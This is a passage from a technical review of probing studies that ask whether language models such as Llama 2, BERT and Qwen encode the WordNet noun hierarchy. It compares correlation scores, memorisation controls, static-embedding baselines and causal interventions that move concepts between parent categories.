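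With both probes, scores are best in the middle or later layers and improve with model size and training. Orhan and colleagues take this agreement as confirmation that their measurements are valid. It is good evidence that the trends do not depend on one loss function, but it can't confirm that 0.4 is the right measure of how much hierarchy Llama 2 contains, because a different linear map of the same hidden states gets a lower correlation and better ranks.

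### What a score of 0.4 means

Suppose we pick two pairs of nouns at random, such as *dog* and *violin*, and *justice* and *oak*, and ask which pair is further apart in WordNet. If the WordNet distances and the probe's distances are both roughly bell-shaped, the distances from a probe with a correlation of 0.41 give the right answer about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the smallest Pythia model's correlation corresponds to 54%. A correlation of 0.4 does not mean that the probe recovers 40% of the hierarchy or of its links.

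Text models score about 0.8 on grammar, which corresponds to 80% on the same kind of question. This doesn't show that Llama 2 represents grammar twice as well as word meaning, because sentences are short and simple rules already predict much of their structure. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, joining each word to the next gave a correlation of 0.58, and context-free word vectors, which can't contain a sentence's grammar, gave 0.44. The best layer of BERT-large reached 0.87. So 0.44 was a failure for grammar, but a similar score on thousands of unfamiliar nouns may be an achievement. The WordNet score should be compared with what a probe could score on WordNet without a trained language model.

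Even a model that understood nouns perfectly could score below 1. In Resnik's small experiment, the number of links between two nouns in WordNet matched people's similarity ratings only moderately, so a model's distances could match human judgments closely and still differ from WordNet's for many pairs of nouns. Ambiguous nouns and the probe's limited number of dimensions lower the score further.

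The score of 0.4 is best read as evidence of coarse structure. It shows that distances between Llama 2's hidden states, after a linear map, carry some information about WordNet distances between nouns outside the training set. The score alone doesn't show whether that information concerns depth, large branches or fine distinctions. Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that they report aggregate scores. Separate correlations within categories such as mammals and dogs would be more informative, because a probe that captured only the top split would score zero on them.

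Pythia and Llama 2 date from 2023, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable. Given the trend with size, newer models could plausibly score higher on WordNet, but related studies have tested them on other graphs. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) reached a correlation of about 0.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and close to zero with an untrained version. Their graphs were small family trees, metro maps and similar structures described in the prompt, and they fitted the probe to maximise a smooth version of the Spearman correlation. In a family tree of five people, at least four of the ten pairs are links. Scores fell as they added people or stations to the graphs, so 0.8 on this task is little guide to the same model's score on 35,352 nouns.

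## Controls, and why studies report different scores

Results on WordNet range from near success to failure. Limisiewicz and Mareček got a correlation of 0.816 with WordNet distances using an ordinary linear probe on BERT-large. Orhan and colleagues got only about 0.42 from Llama 2, although even the smaller version they used has about 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) reported that linear probes failed to recover WordNet's structure at all.

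These results probably don't contradict one another, because the three studies tested their probes on very different tasks. Two other studies help show which differences matter. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) varied whether the test words had already appeared in the probe's training data. Cao and colleagues tested whether a probe can recognise hypernyms when the two words come from different sentences.

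| Study | Test pairs | Test words also in the training data? | Model's input | Probe | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | Two nouns or two verbs in one sentence | Usually | Sentences from the web | Linear, distance | Correlation 0.816 |
| Orhan and colleagues | Any two of 35,352 nouns | No | Names without context | Linear, distance | Correlation 0.42 |
| Aspillaga and colleagues | A concept and a possible hypernym | No | Dictionary definitions | Network with one hidden layer | F1 0.82 |
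| Ravichander and colleagues | A noun and one of nine possible hypernyms | Varied | Wikipedia sentences | Network with one hidden layer | Accuracy above 90% or below 60% |
| Cao and colleagues | Two nouns from different sentences | No | Sentences from published articles | Bilinear | F1 0.49 |

Only the two correlations are on the same scale, and even they cover different pairs of words.

### Why 0.82 and 0.42 are not comparable

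Limisiewicz and Mareček took their sentences from the English Web Treebank. They looked up each noun or verb in WordNet by its dictionary form and correct part of speech. This distinguishes the noun *time* from the verb, but not the noun's different senses, and they don't specify how they chose among those. Like Hewitt and Manning, they computed correlations within sentences and averaged them. They report a single score of 0.816 for nouns and verbs together, so the score for nouns alone could be higher or lower.

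A sentence contains only a few nouns, so each correlation covers a short list of distances. Short lists can't explain the higher score, because they tend to lower a Spearman correlation. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, a probe that scores 0.41 on a long list would average about 0.35 on lists of five and 0.28 on lists of two.

The choice of model is also unlikely to explain the different scores. On Cao and colleagues' hypernym task, ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model with 395 million parameters, did almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Aspillaga and colleagues found BERT-large slightly ahead of the largest GPT-2 model, which reads from left to right as Llama does. Neither result suggests that BERT-large contains twice as much of the hierarchy as Llama 2.

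Cao and colleagues suspect that pairs from the same sentence gave the BERT probe a shortcut. BERT computes each word's hidden state partly from the other words in the sentence, so the hidden state for *dog* may already contain information about a *cat* mentioned later. A probe could use this information to predict how the two are related, but the information would be missing if the nouns came from separate documents. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. A direct test would fit the same probe to the same nouns in BERT-large, with the two nouns in each pair taken from different sentences.

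A simpler explanation is that the probe had already seen most of the test words. Limisiewicz and Mareček divided their data by sentence, so common nouns occur in both the training and the test sentences. The WordNet distance between two senses is the same in every sentence, so a probe that has learned the distance between *dog* and *cat* in training can reuse it on the test sentences.

A linear probe could memorize where many nouns belong in the WordNet hierarchy. If each noun had one fixed hidden state in BERT-large, the probe's linear map could put up to 1,024 nouns almost anywhere. Real hidden states change with the sentence, which makes memorizing positions harder. But a fairly small set of frequent nouns makes up a large share of the nouns in ordinary text, so a probe that positioned only those nouns well would get many test pairs right, even if the hidden states contained no hierarchy.

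The two studies differ in at least five documented ways: the model, the parts of speech, the source of the pairs, the use of context and the novelty of the test words. It is an inference that novelty accounts for most of the gap between their scores, but other experiments show that it can have a very large effect.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Ravichander and colleagues started with 576 nouns that have only one sense in WordNet, each from one of nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower or vegetable. They put each noun and each hypernym into Wikipedia sentences, took the BERT vectors for the two words and trained a small network to decide whether the second word was a hypernym of the first.

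Half of the pairs were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The false pairs were also fairly hard. For example, *skyscraper* might be paired with *vehicle*, which, like *building*, is a kind of object. The network therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting that two words were roughly similar.

They tested the network in two ways. In the easier test, the nouns were new but the hypernyms had appeared in training. In the harder test, both words were new. According to Cao and colleagues, accuracy was above 90% in the easier test and below 60% in the harder one. (They describe the easier test the wrong way round, as one with a familiar noun and a new hypernym.)

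In the easier test, the network only needs to learn what the vectors for birds have in common, and likewise for the other categories. The harder test requires it to learn the general relation "is a kind of", because it has to apply what it learned from, say, birds and vehicles to trees. The low accuracy suggests that it didn't learn this relation, though it had only nine hypernyms to learn from. A network trained on hundreds of hypernyms might have done better with the same BERT vectors.

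The test used by Orhan and colleagues resembles the easier version, with new nouns but mostly familiar categories. Limisiewicz and Mareček gave their probe an even easier task, since both words in a test pair had usually appeared in training. Scores are highest when both words are familiar, lower for new nouns in familiar categories, and lowest when both the nouns and the categories are new, although the scores come from different measures.

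### A classifier that succeeds and a tree that doesn't

Aspillaga and colleagues report in a single sentence that their linear probes failed, and they give no scores. They conclude that models do not encode word meaning in linear subspaces. This conclusion is hard to assess without knowing what they fitted or what they counted as success. If success meant rebuilding the hierarchy link by link, the probe with a correlation of 0.42 on Llama 2 would also have failed.

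Their main task may also have been impossible for a distance probe. The task is to decide whether the second of two concepts is a hypernym of the first, and a distance probe gives *poodle–dog* and *dog–poodle* the same distance. They don't specify whether they used the linear probe on this task, but if they did, its failure would be weak evidence against a linear hierarchy.

They then used a network with one hidden layer of 384 units. Its data came from WordNet's definitions, in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. Each example combined a concept, one of its direct or indirect hypernyms, and a third concept unrelated to either. These three concepts form six ordered pairs, only one of which is a true hypernym pair. Training weighted the true pair as heavily as the five false ones combined.

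The researchers put 70% of the synsets in the training set and divided the rest equally between validation and testing, with no concept or word in more than one set. Where possible, they also made each concept appear equally often as the more general and the more specific member of a pair. Otherwise the network could have done well by learning that *animal* is usually a hypernym, without using the other word.

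The network reached an F1 of 0.82 with BERT-large's vectors and 0.77 with word2vec's. Replacing the models' vectors with random ones lowered accuracy to about 50%, so the network couldn't solve the task by itself, and its success must come from how the models arrange their vectors. This is a good control, but the baseline for F1 is higher than 50%, because always answering yes would score 0.67 on a balanced test. BERT-large is about 0.15 above that baseline and word2vec about 0.10.

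The overall scores don't show the large differences between categories. For artifacts, BERT scored 0.82 and word2vec 0.71. For substances, word2vec was slightly ahead, with 0.76 against 0.74. All nine models scored poorly on taxonomic groups, such as families and genera of plants, where BERT scored only 0.48. Aspillaga and colleagues suspect that the sentences are the cause, since a definition often still makes sense when one group's name is replaced with another's.

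They also used the classifier to rebuild a small part of WordNet. They chose 46 concepts that were absent from training and whose relations are easy to recognise, then looked for the tree that best fitted the classifier's predictions. BERT's tree had the main categories roughly right but many of the finer links wrong. On average, it took 49 edits (insertions, deletions and label changes) to correct the tree, or just over one per concept. That was the best result of the nine models; word2vec needed 59.

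A classifier can score an F1 of 0.82 and still produce such a poor tree because building the tree involves far more chances for error. Forty-six concepts form 2,070 ordered pairs, of which only 45 are direct links in a tree. A classifier that wrongly accepted 10% of the unrelated pairs would propose nearly 200 false links. The balanced test contains far fewer false pairs for each true one, so it greatly understates this problem.

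The result is therefore quite close to that of Orhan and colleagues, who found with linear probes that broad categories are easier to recover than exact links. It isn't strong evidence that the hierarchy is non-linear, because the study includes no linear score to compare with the classifier's.

### Hypernyms in separate sentences

Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid several of these problems. They used SemCor, a collection of articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. They kept only single-word nouns, which left 68,228 occurrences of 10,409 synsets. They dropped every pair whose words occurred in the same sentence, and no word in the test set appeared in the training set in any form.

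Their probe chooses between seven answers: hypernym, hyponym, whole, part, synonym, antonym and unrelated. For each relation r, it has a matrix W_r and computes the score

e_wᵀ W_r e_v

where e_w and e_v are the vectors of the two words. It then picks the relation with the highest score. The probe is called bilinear because the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of either vector when the other is held fixed. Unlike a distance, the score can change when the words trade places, so the probe can learn which word is more general.

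For hypernyms, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.49. Much of that doesn't come from the model. Cao and colleagues trained the same probe on random vectors of the same length, which let it learn only how common each answer is, and subtracted its score:

| Model | F1 for hypernyms | After subtracting the random control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ModernBERT | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| LLaDA 8B | 0.41 | 0.19 |
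| fastText | – | 0.12 |

LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. FastText is a static word embedding that builds each word's vector from pieces of the word.

The probe had trouble identifying which word in a pair was the hypernym. Cao and colleagues counted a hypernym pair as correct only if the probe classified it as "hypernym" in one order and "hyponym" in the other. By this standard, the probe was correct on about 25% of the hypernym pairs for Llama, 18 percentage points more than the random control.

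They also tested whether a probe trained only on direct links would recognise indirect ones, such as the link from *robin* to *animal* through *bird*. Llama's F1 stayed more than 0.10 above the control for hypernyms two to six links away, then declined and fell below the control at nine links. Aspillaga and colleagues likewise found that *chihuahua–dog* is much easier to recognise than *chihuahua–entity*, even though they had included indirect pairs in training. A model can thus separate animals from artifacts without placing *animal* and *entity* in positions that identify them as hypernyms of everything below them.

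The bilinear probe had no hidden layer and did better than chance on new words in separate sentences, which is evidence against the claim that linear methods find nothing. But the margin is modest, and a few frequent words may have a large influence on it. The 769,979 hypernym examples come from only 3,571 pairs of senses, an average of about 216 per pair.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much context matters. In one set of tests, Cao and colleagues hid the word from the model. In another, they kept the word but disrupted the model's attention, which it uses to draw on the rest of the sentence. Hiding the word lowered Llama's F1 for hypernyms by 0.17 on average, while disrupting attention lowered it by 0.06. Disrupting attention had the larger effect on ModernBERT, lowering its F1 by 0.15, compared with 0.11 for hiding the word.

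If Llama 2 behaves like Llama 3.1, presenting nouns without a sentence probably did not lower its score much, though it might lower BERT's more. Context could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.816 and 0.42, but probably not most of it.

### What static embeddings can already do

Comparison with static word embeddings shows how much of a score requires a modern language model. In one of the studies above, fastText gets about half of Llama's score for hypernyms after the random control. In another, word2vec comes within 0.05 of BERT-large on the classifier's F1.

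These comparisons aren't quite fair to the static embeddings. Llama 3.1's vectors have 4,096 numbers and fastText's have 300, so each of the bilinear probe's matrices has 186 times as many parameters for Llama. The random control corrects for what the larger probe can learn from the frequency of the answers, but it doesn't show how that probe would score on a static embedding with 4,096 numbers.

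In the classifier study, BERT also received WordNet's definitions, which word2vec did not. These definitions often name a concept's hypernym, as in a definition of *poodle* that begins by calling it a dog. Because BERT is a contextual model, it can incorporate such clues into a word's hidden state. How much this helped BERT is unknown.

Ravichander and colleagues made another comparison, which needed no trained probe. They gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and recorded which of the nine categories it considered most likely. For word2vec, they chose the category whose vector was closest to the noun's. These are the results for all 576 nouns:

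| | BERT | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Singular ("A robin is a ___") | 68% | 61% |
| Plural ("Robins are ___") | 44% | 55% |
| Both correct | 37% | 44% |

BERT's most likely category for "Robins are ___" was *flowers*. Knowing what kind of thing a robin is should not depend on whether the word is singular or plural, and the older, much simpler method was more consistent by this standard. However, the test partly measures how BERT completes sentences, so BERT could fail it even if its hidden state for *robin* is close to those for other birds.

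Despite results like these, static embeddings have received little attention in this area. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) notes that, apart from recent work on BERT, few researchers had probed embeddings for hypernyms.

### Random trees and control tasks

When Limisiewicz and Mareček fitted their ordinary probe to random trees, it reached a correlation of only 0.242 with the trees' distances, even on the sentences used to fit it. They suggest part of this correlation comes from rules that hold in every tree. For example, if X is one link from Y and Y is one link from Z, X must be two links from Z.

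They define selectivity as the average score on real structures minus the average score on random ones. It was 0.673 for the ordinary probe and 0.713 for the orthogonal probe, which scored slightly lower on WordNet but memorised less. For WordNet distance alone, the difference was 0.574 for the ordinary probe and 0.583 for the orthogonal one.

This control shows that the probe couldn't memorise thousands of unrelated trees. The random trees seem to have differed from sentence to sentence, which would explain why they were scored only on training sentences. Memorising WordNet would be easier, because a probe could learn the position of *dog* in the hierarchy from all the training sentences that contain the word. The control's low score of 0.242 therefore doesn't rule out that memorised word positions contributed a lot to the 0.816.

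*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduces a better control, the control task, which keeps the random structure the same for each word. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so *dog* could be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

They fitted probes to hidden states from ELMo, an early contextual model:

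| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on real tags, which means many probes are larger than they need to be.

The linear probe's result is more worrying for WordNet, because a linear map learned most of an arbitrary assignment of tags to words. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a random version, in which each vocabulary word was randomly assigned to always attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. Linearity alone is therefore a weak safeguard against memorization when the test words have appeared in training.

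Memorisation can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on real tags than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify individual words.

Something similar may have happened with WordNet. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested mostly familiar words and found WordNet distances clearest at layer 6 of BERT-large. Aspillaga and colleagues tested unfamiliar words and got their best results from layer 14 of the same model. The two probes differ in too many ways for this to be firm evidence, but the results fit the idea that the earlier peak partly reflects word identity.

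A control task for WordNet could keep the shape of the hierarchy but shuffle the words, so that *dog* might take *justice*'s position in the hierarchy in every sentence. The probe would learn these false distances from training sentences and predict them in new ones. If it still reached a correlation of 0.6, most of the original 0.816 could be memorisation, whereas a correlation of only 0.1 would make the original result much more convincing. Limisiewicz and Mareček did not run this control.

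The same control would add almost nothing to Orhan and colleagues' study, because testing on held-out words already controls for this kind of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can't do better than chance on a control task for words it hasn't seen. The test nouns in WordNet–Nouns are all unseen, so any probe should score close to zero on a shuffled hierarchy.

Holding out words also helps to answer an objection from Pimentel and colleagues, who see no difference between learning a task and finding structure in the hidden states. They propose measuring how much information a contextual model adds to a baseline that has only the identity of each word. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT provided more information than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. For labelling grammatical relations, it provided more in all eleven, but at most 12% more.

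For nouns without a sentence, the hidden state depends only on the noun, so it adds exactly zero information in Pimentel and colleagues' sense. Their measure therefore can't distinguish Llama 2's hidden states from a list of random vectors. Random vectors are useless for a new noun, as the 50% accuracy in the classifier study shows. A probe can place a new noun correctly only if the model puts it near related nouns or along directions that the probe has already learned. A score on held-out nouns tests for this arrangement, so it is meaningful even though the hidden states add no information.

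### Names that share a word

Holding out synsets doesn't remove the overlap between names such as *dog* and *hunting dog*. Orhan and colleagues raise this problem for their speech models, which received recordings of the names. Even a model that hasn't learned English could detect the sounds that the two recordings share.

To measure this, they fitted the same probes to speech models that had learned from other kinds of sound. Each score is the highest correlation across layers:

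| Training data | 30 million parameters | 94 million | 315 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 0.044 | 0.065 | – |
| Music | 0.080 | 0.070 | – |
| French speech | – | – | 0.126 |
| English speech | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.147 |

The best English model scores 0.147, while the models for music and environmental sounds score 0.04 to 0.08, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of English because the English model is larger. At 30 million parameters, the English model does no better than the music model. At 94 million, it scores 0.03 to 0.04 higher, and at 315 million, it scores 0.02 higher than the French model. Orhan and colleagues conclude that most of the speech models' scores come from the sound of the names. The controls support this, though speech made up an estimated 8% of the environmental sound model's training data.

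Names probably contain other clues to the hierarchy besides shared words. Many abstract nouns end in *-ness* or *-ity*, and many names of people in *-er*. The length of a name may also help, because longer names tend to be more specific. For example, *hunting dog* takes longer to say than *dog* and lies below it in the hierarchy. A probe that measured only the length of a recording would have some information about depth, enough to produce a small correlation with path distance.

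The nearest-neighbour test did show an effect of learning English. The English model scored higher than the model for environmental sounds in 167 of the 187 categories with more than 100 words (89%), with an average gain of about 0.1 in F1. The English model therefore seems to represent some word meanings, although the correlation over all pairs barely reflects this.

The smallest Pythia model scored 0.118, slightly less than the speech model trained on French, which served as a control. The Pythia model's score could therefore come entirely from clues in the names' form. This is much less likely for Llama 2, which scored 0.42, more than three times the French model's score.

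Shared words could matter more for text models than for speech models, so the speech controls don't set an upper limit on what the form of a name can contribute in a text model. Two recordings of *dog* differ a little, and a speech model has to detect the similarity. In text, *dog* and *hunting dog* can share the same token. If the hidden state for *hunting dog* is an average over its two tokens, half of it comes from the token for *dog*, and even a network with random weights would place the two names close together.

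### Controls still missing for the text models

Orhan and colleagues include an untrained speech model in their plot of scores by layer, but they report no scores for untrained versions of Llama 2 or Pythia. This is the most important gap, because an untrained text model receives the same tokens as the trained one but has learned nothing about their meaning. Its score would show how well the probe can score using only shared tokens and the length of names.

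Some of their other results partly fill the gap. Pythia's score rises during training while the nouns and their spelling stay the same, and larger Pythia models score higher than smaller ones. Shared tokens alone can't easily explain either trend, unless training makes those tokens easier to recover with a linear map. Probing an untrained model would show how much of the final score is present before training. This would be easy to test, since Pythia's public checkpoints include the untrained network.

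Another missing control is the same 200-dimensional probe applied to static embeddings of the same nouns, such as those from word2vec or GloVe. The low scores in the models' first layers can't replace this control, because initial token vectors often represent pieces of words and serve as input for many further layers, while word2vec's vectors are the final product of its training. If word2vec scored 0.35, Llama 2's 0.42 would be a small improvement on a method from 2013.

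Other checks need no additional model. One is to score only test names that share no word with any training name. Another is to shuffle nouns only among places at the same depth in the hierarchy and refit the probe. The shuffled hierarchy would preserve how specific each noun is but not which branch it belongs to. If the probe still scored 0.2 on it, about half of the original correlation could come from depth.

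To explain the gap between BERT-large and Llama 2 directly, someone would have to run both models through both designs, which none of these controls does. BERT-large could process the 35,352 isolated nouns, with the same split into training and test words, and Llama 2 could process the sentences from the web. If BERT-large fell to around 0.3 or 0.4 on the isolated nouns and Llama 2 rose to around 0.8 on the sentences, the gap would come from the difference between the tests. If BERT-large kept its lead on both, something about how it represents nouns would need a new explanation.

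## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A language model can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose one coordinate of every noun's hidden state is high for animals and low for plants, but no later layer uses it. A probe could separate animals from plants perfectly using that coordinate, yet deleting it would not change the model's output. The probe's score would be the same if the later layers did use the coordinate, because fitting a probe doesn't involve those layers.

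Researchers test whether a model uses the structure by changing a hidden state and observing how the output changes. They can remove the probe's subspace, so that nouns no longer differ along its directions. They can also move a hidden state from one parent's direction to another's. For example, after they move Paris from the direction for French cities to the one for German cities, a model that uses the structure should treat Paris as a German city. In both cases, researchers need to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, since any large enough change disrupts a model.

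Orhan and colleagues ran no such test and limit their claim to representation.

### Readable information that a model ignores

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed six linguistic properties from BERT's last hidden states, one at a time. For each property, they fitted a linear classifier, deleted the directions it used and fitted a new classifier to what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time because the word was visible in its input.

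| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

A probe predicted quite well whether a word started a phrase (guessing would be right 59% of the time), but removing this information did not make BERT's output worse. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's output depended on that information. The last row is hard to interpret because this version of BERT has only 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 of them would ruin its output.

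Even when the model uses something in the probe's subspace, it may not be the property the researchers had in mind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The same problem could arise with WordNet, since *animal* is a much more common word than *poodle*.

A probe can also include directions that have little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into many features of Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that were important to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%.

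Hidden states can also affect a model's output when a probe can hardly read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states of image patches containing objects affected the model's count, although a linear probe could hardly read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count easily, but changing the hidden states of those patches had no effect. The layer with the best probe score is therefore not necessarily the one to intervene on.

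Comparing models is a poor substitute for intervening. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) fitted structural probes for grammar to 32 models and found that the probe scores did not significantly predict how well the models told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models might all use the parse trees about equally well, so this doesn't prove that they ignore them. But it does mean that Llama 2's higher semantic score is weak evidence that it uses the noun hierarchy more than Pythia does.

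### Moving Paris to Germany

Sakata and colleagues came closer to the test needed for WordNet. In each of four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B), they estimated a linear map for each step up their five separate hierarchies, such as from city to country or from country to region, for a total of 12 maps per model.

They did not fit these maps to labels, as one fits an ordinary probe. Instead, they ran the model on a child and its parent, such as *Tokyo* and *Japan*, and calculated how a small change in the child's hidden state at one layer would change the parent's at a later layer. Averaging over eight examples gave a matrix W and an offset b, with

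parent's hidden state ≈ W × (child's hidden state) + b

They then used an approximate inverse of W to turn the hidden state for *Japan* into a direction that children of Japan should share. They averaged this direction over several examples and scaled it to length 1. Since W comes from the model's own computation, these directions seem more likely to affect the output than those from a probe fitted only to distances.

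To turn Paris into a German city, they change its hidden state h to

h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

where v_Germany and v_France are the two directions and β sets the strength, which was 0.085 for Llama 3.1 8B. If h has length 10, the edit adds 0.85 of Germany's direction and subtracts 0.85 of France's. If the two directions are at right angles, the whole change has length 1.2, or 12% of the hidden state. They make this edit at every layer, on the last token of *Paris*, and then compare the probabilities of the two countries as the answer. The edit succeeds if *Germany* is now more probable than *France*.

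Paris only illustrates the arithmetic, because the test places were all in Asia and Africa. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy is how often the child's hidden state matched its true parent's direction best:

| Hierarchy | Accuracy | Intervention success | Success with a linear classifier's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
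| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The average success was 0.56, while random changes of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time. This is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses something along these directions when it names a parent.

The criterion is lenient, though, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test, the new parent ranked first among all the answer choices 31% of the time, up from 1% before the edit. The edits also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied an edit to an item whose parent was neither the old nor the new one (like using a France-to-Germany edit on Madrid), 21% of previously correct answers became wrong.

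The success rate also depends on how the question is worded. The figures above come from multiple-choice prompts. With plain sentences such as "Paris is part of", the same model's average success was 0.80.

High accuracy did not guarantee a successful intervention. For organisms, Qwen3 14B had an accuracy of 0.76 but an intervention success of only 0.12. Sakata and colleagues interpret this as the model containing information that it hardly uses, but they may instead have edited the wrong directions. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), directions built by hand did no better than chance at changing which of two values another Qwen model would choose, while a four-dimensional subspace trained to change the choice gave full control. A failed intervention is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

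### What the filter does to the numbers

Sakata and colleagues dropped the items whose parent the model couldn't pick out. This makes sense for an intervention, which can't redirect an answer the model doesn't have, but it raises accuracy compared with a test on all items. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 44% of the most specific research topics remained. If accuracy on those was 0.52 and the method failed on all the others, accuracy on the full set would be 0.23.

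The filter also helps explain why random changes almost never succeed. Before any change, the model prefers the original parent for nearly every item, so a change with no effect counts as a failure. Without the filter, some items would count as successes only because the model already preferred the wrong parent.

The choice of test items can greatly affect the measured intervention success. When Sakata and colleagues kept only the items that all four models had answered correctly, Llama 3.1 8B's intervention success on research topics fell from 0.33 to 0.12.

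### Different subspaces with a similar shape

Accuracy and intervention success were both highest when the inverse map kept about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues found this range by trying different values on the test data, so it is approximate. It isn't comparable to the WordNet probe's 200 dimensions, because Sakata and colleagues used that many for one step in one hierarchy, while the WordNet probe has to fit every branch of the noun graph into 200.

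The subspaces also differed between hierarchies. A single map for all hierarchies still had an accuracy of 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B, but its intervention success was only 0.36. Using one map per hierarchy raised this to 0.51, and adding separate maps for each level raised it to 0.56. When Sakata and colleagues applied a map from one hierarchy to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high while interventions mostly failed. The WordNet probe also uses a single map for animals, feelings, tools and everything else, so it may be reading signals that are common to many branches but have little influence on the output.

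Although the subspaces differ, Sakata and colleagues argue that the concepts inside them are arranged similarly. They grew a ball around each concept's direction and recorded when the balls merged into clusters or formed loops. These records differed by an average of 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline, such as random vectors or ordinary text. The similarity is suggestive, but some of it may come from using the same method to produce the directions for all five hierarchies. The comparison also covers only the overall shape of each cloud of points, so it doesn't show that any particular link is in the right place.

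### Do higher levels follow?

If a model uses the structure of a hierarchy, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it to Western Europe and Europe, while moving it to China should leave it in Eastern Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and asking separately about each higher level.

Some edits worked at every level. After an edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. Overall, edits that moved a place to another continent changed the country 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. For people, edits that should have changed both the occupation and the broader class above it changed the occupation 4% of the time and the broader class 71%.

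This pattern is odd if the model infers higher categories step by step from the direct parent, because the continent should then change only when the country does. The edit seems more likely to move an item into a broad region of the space without fixing its exact position. That would fit the evidence from distance probes, which also recover large categories better than exact links.

The higher levels stayed the same in 85% of the cases where they were supposed to for places. But an edit that had no effect would also pass this test, and the method with the weakest edits passed it most often. Across all five hierarchies, only 35% of the intended changes occurred, and in 86% of the failures the model's top answer stayed the same.

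### Trees given in the prompt

Dawes and colleagues directly tested whether a model uses distance and depth, but with small trees of numbered nodes rather than word meanings. The largest model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained for reasoning, was right 88.5% of the time on their path-finding task. They fitted a five-dimensional distance probe and a one-dimensional depth probe, removed all six dimensions from every hidden state at layer 31, and had the model answer again.

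Accuracy fell sharply after the subspace was removed. Removing the six strongest directions of variation in the model's reasoning text lowered accuracy by about the same amount, and removing the six strongest in the hidden states for the tree's nodes lowered it somewhat more. Dawes and colleagues also compared their subspace with a random one of the same size.

These baselines are not enough to show that the model uses the tree structure. The probes were limited to the ten strongest directions of the node tokens, which contained about 90% of the tokens' variation in most layers. Removing almost any six of those ten might do serious damage, even if those six don't encode distances in the tree. A better control would remove six random directions from the same ten.

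The evidence was weaker on less artificial tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, another language model judged which steps of a solution depended on which, and the probes used the resulting graph. Removing the distance subspace made the reasoning model fail 5.5% of the problems it had originally solved, compared with 2.7% for a random subspace, a difference of only about 10 problems. In an older 14-billion-parameter chat model, removing the distance subspace caused 34% to fail, compared with 6% for a random subspace. Dawes and colleagues attribute the larger effect to the older model being more fragile, not to a better representation of the hierarchy.

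On HiBench questions that ask for the common ancestor of nodes in a tree, the model originally got 33 of 82 right. After the probe's subspace was removed, 17 of those 33 answers were still correct, compared with 24 after removing a random one. But removing the probe's subspace also made 16 wrong answers right, so the total was still 33. The subspace clearly affected the answers, but the model may not have needed it.

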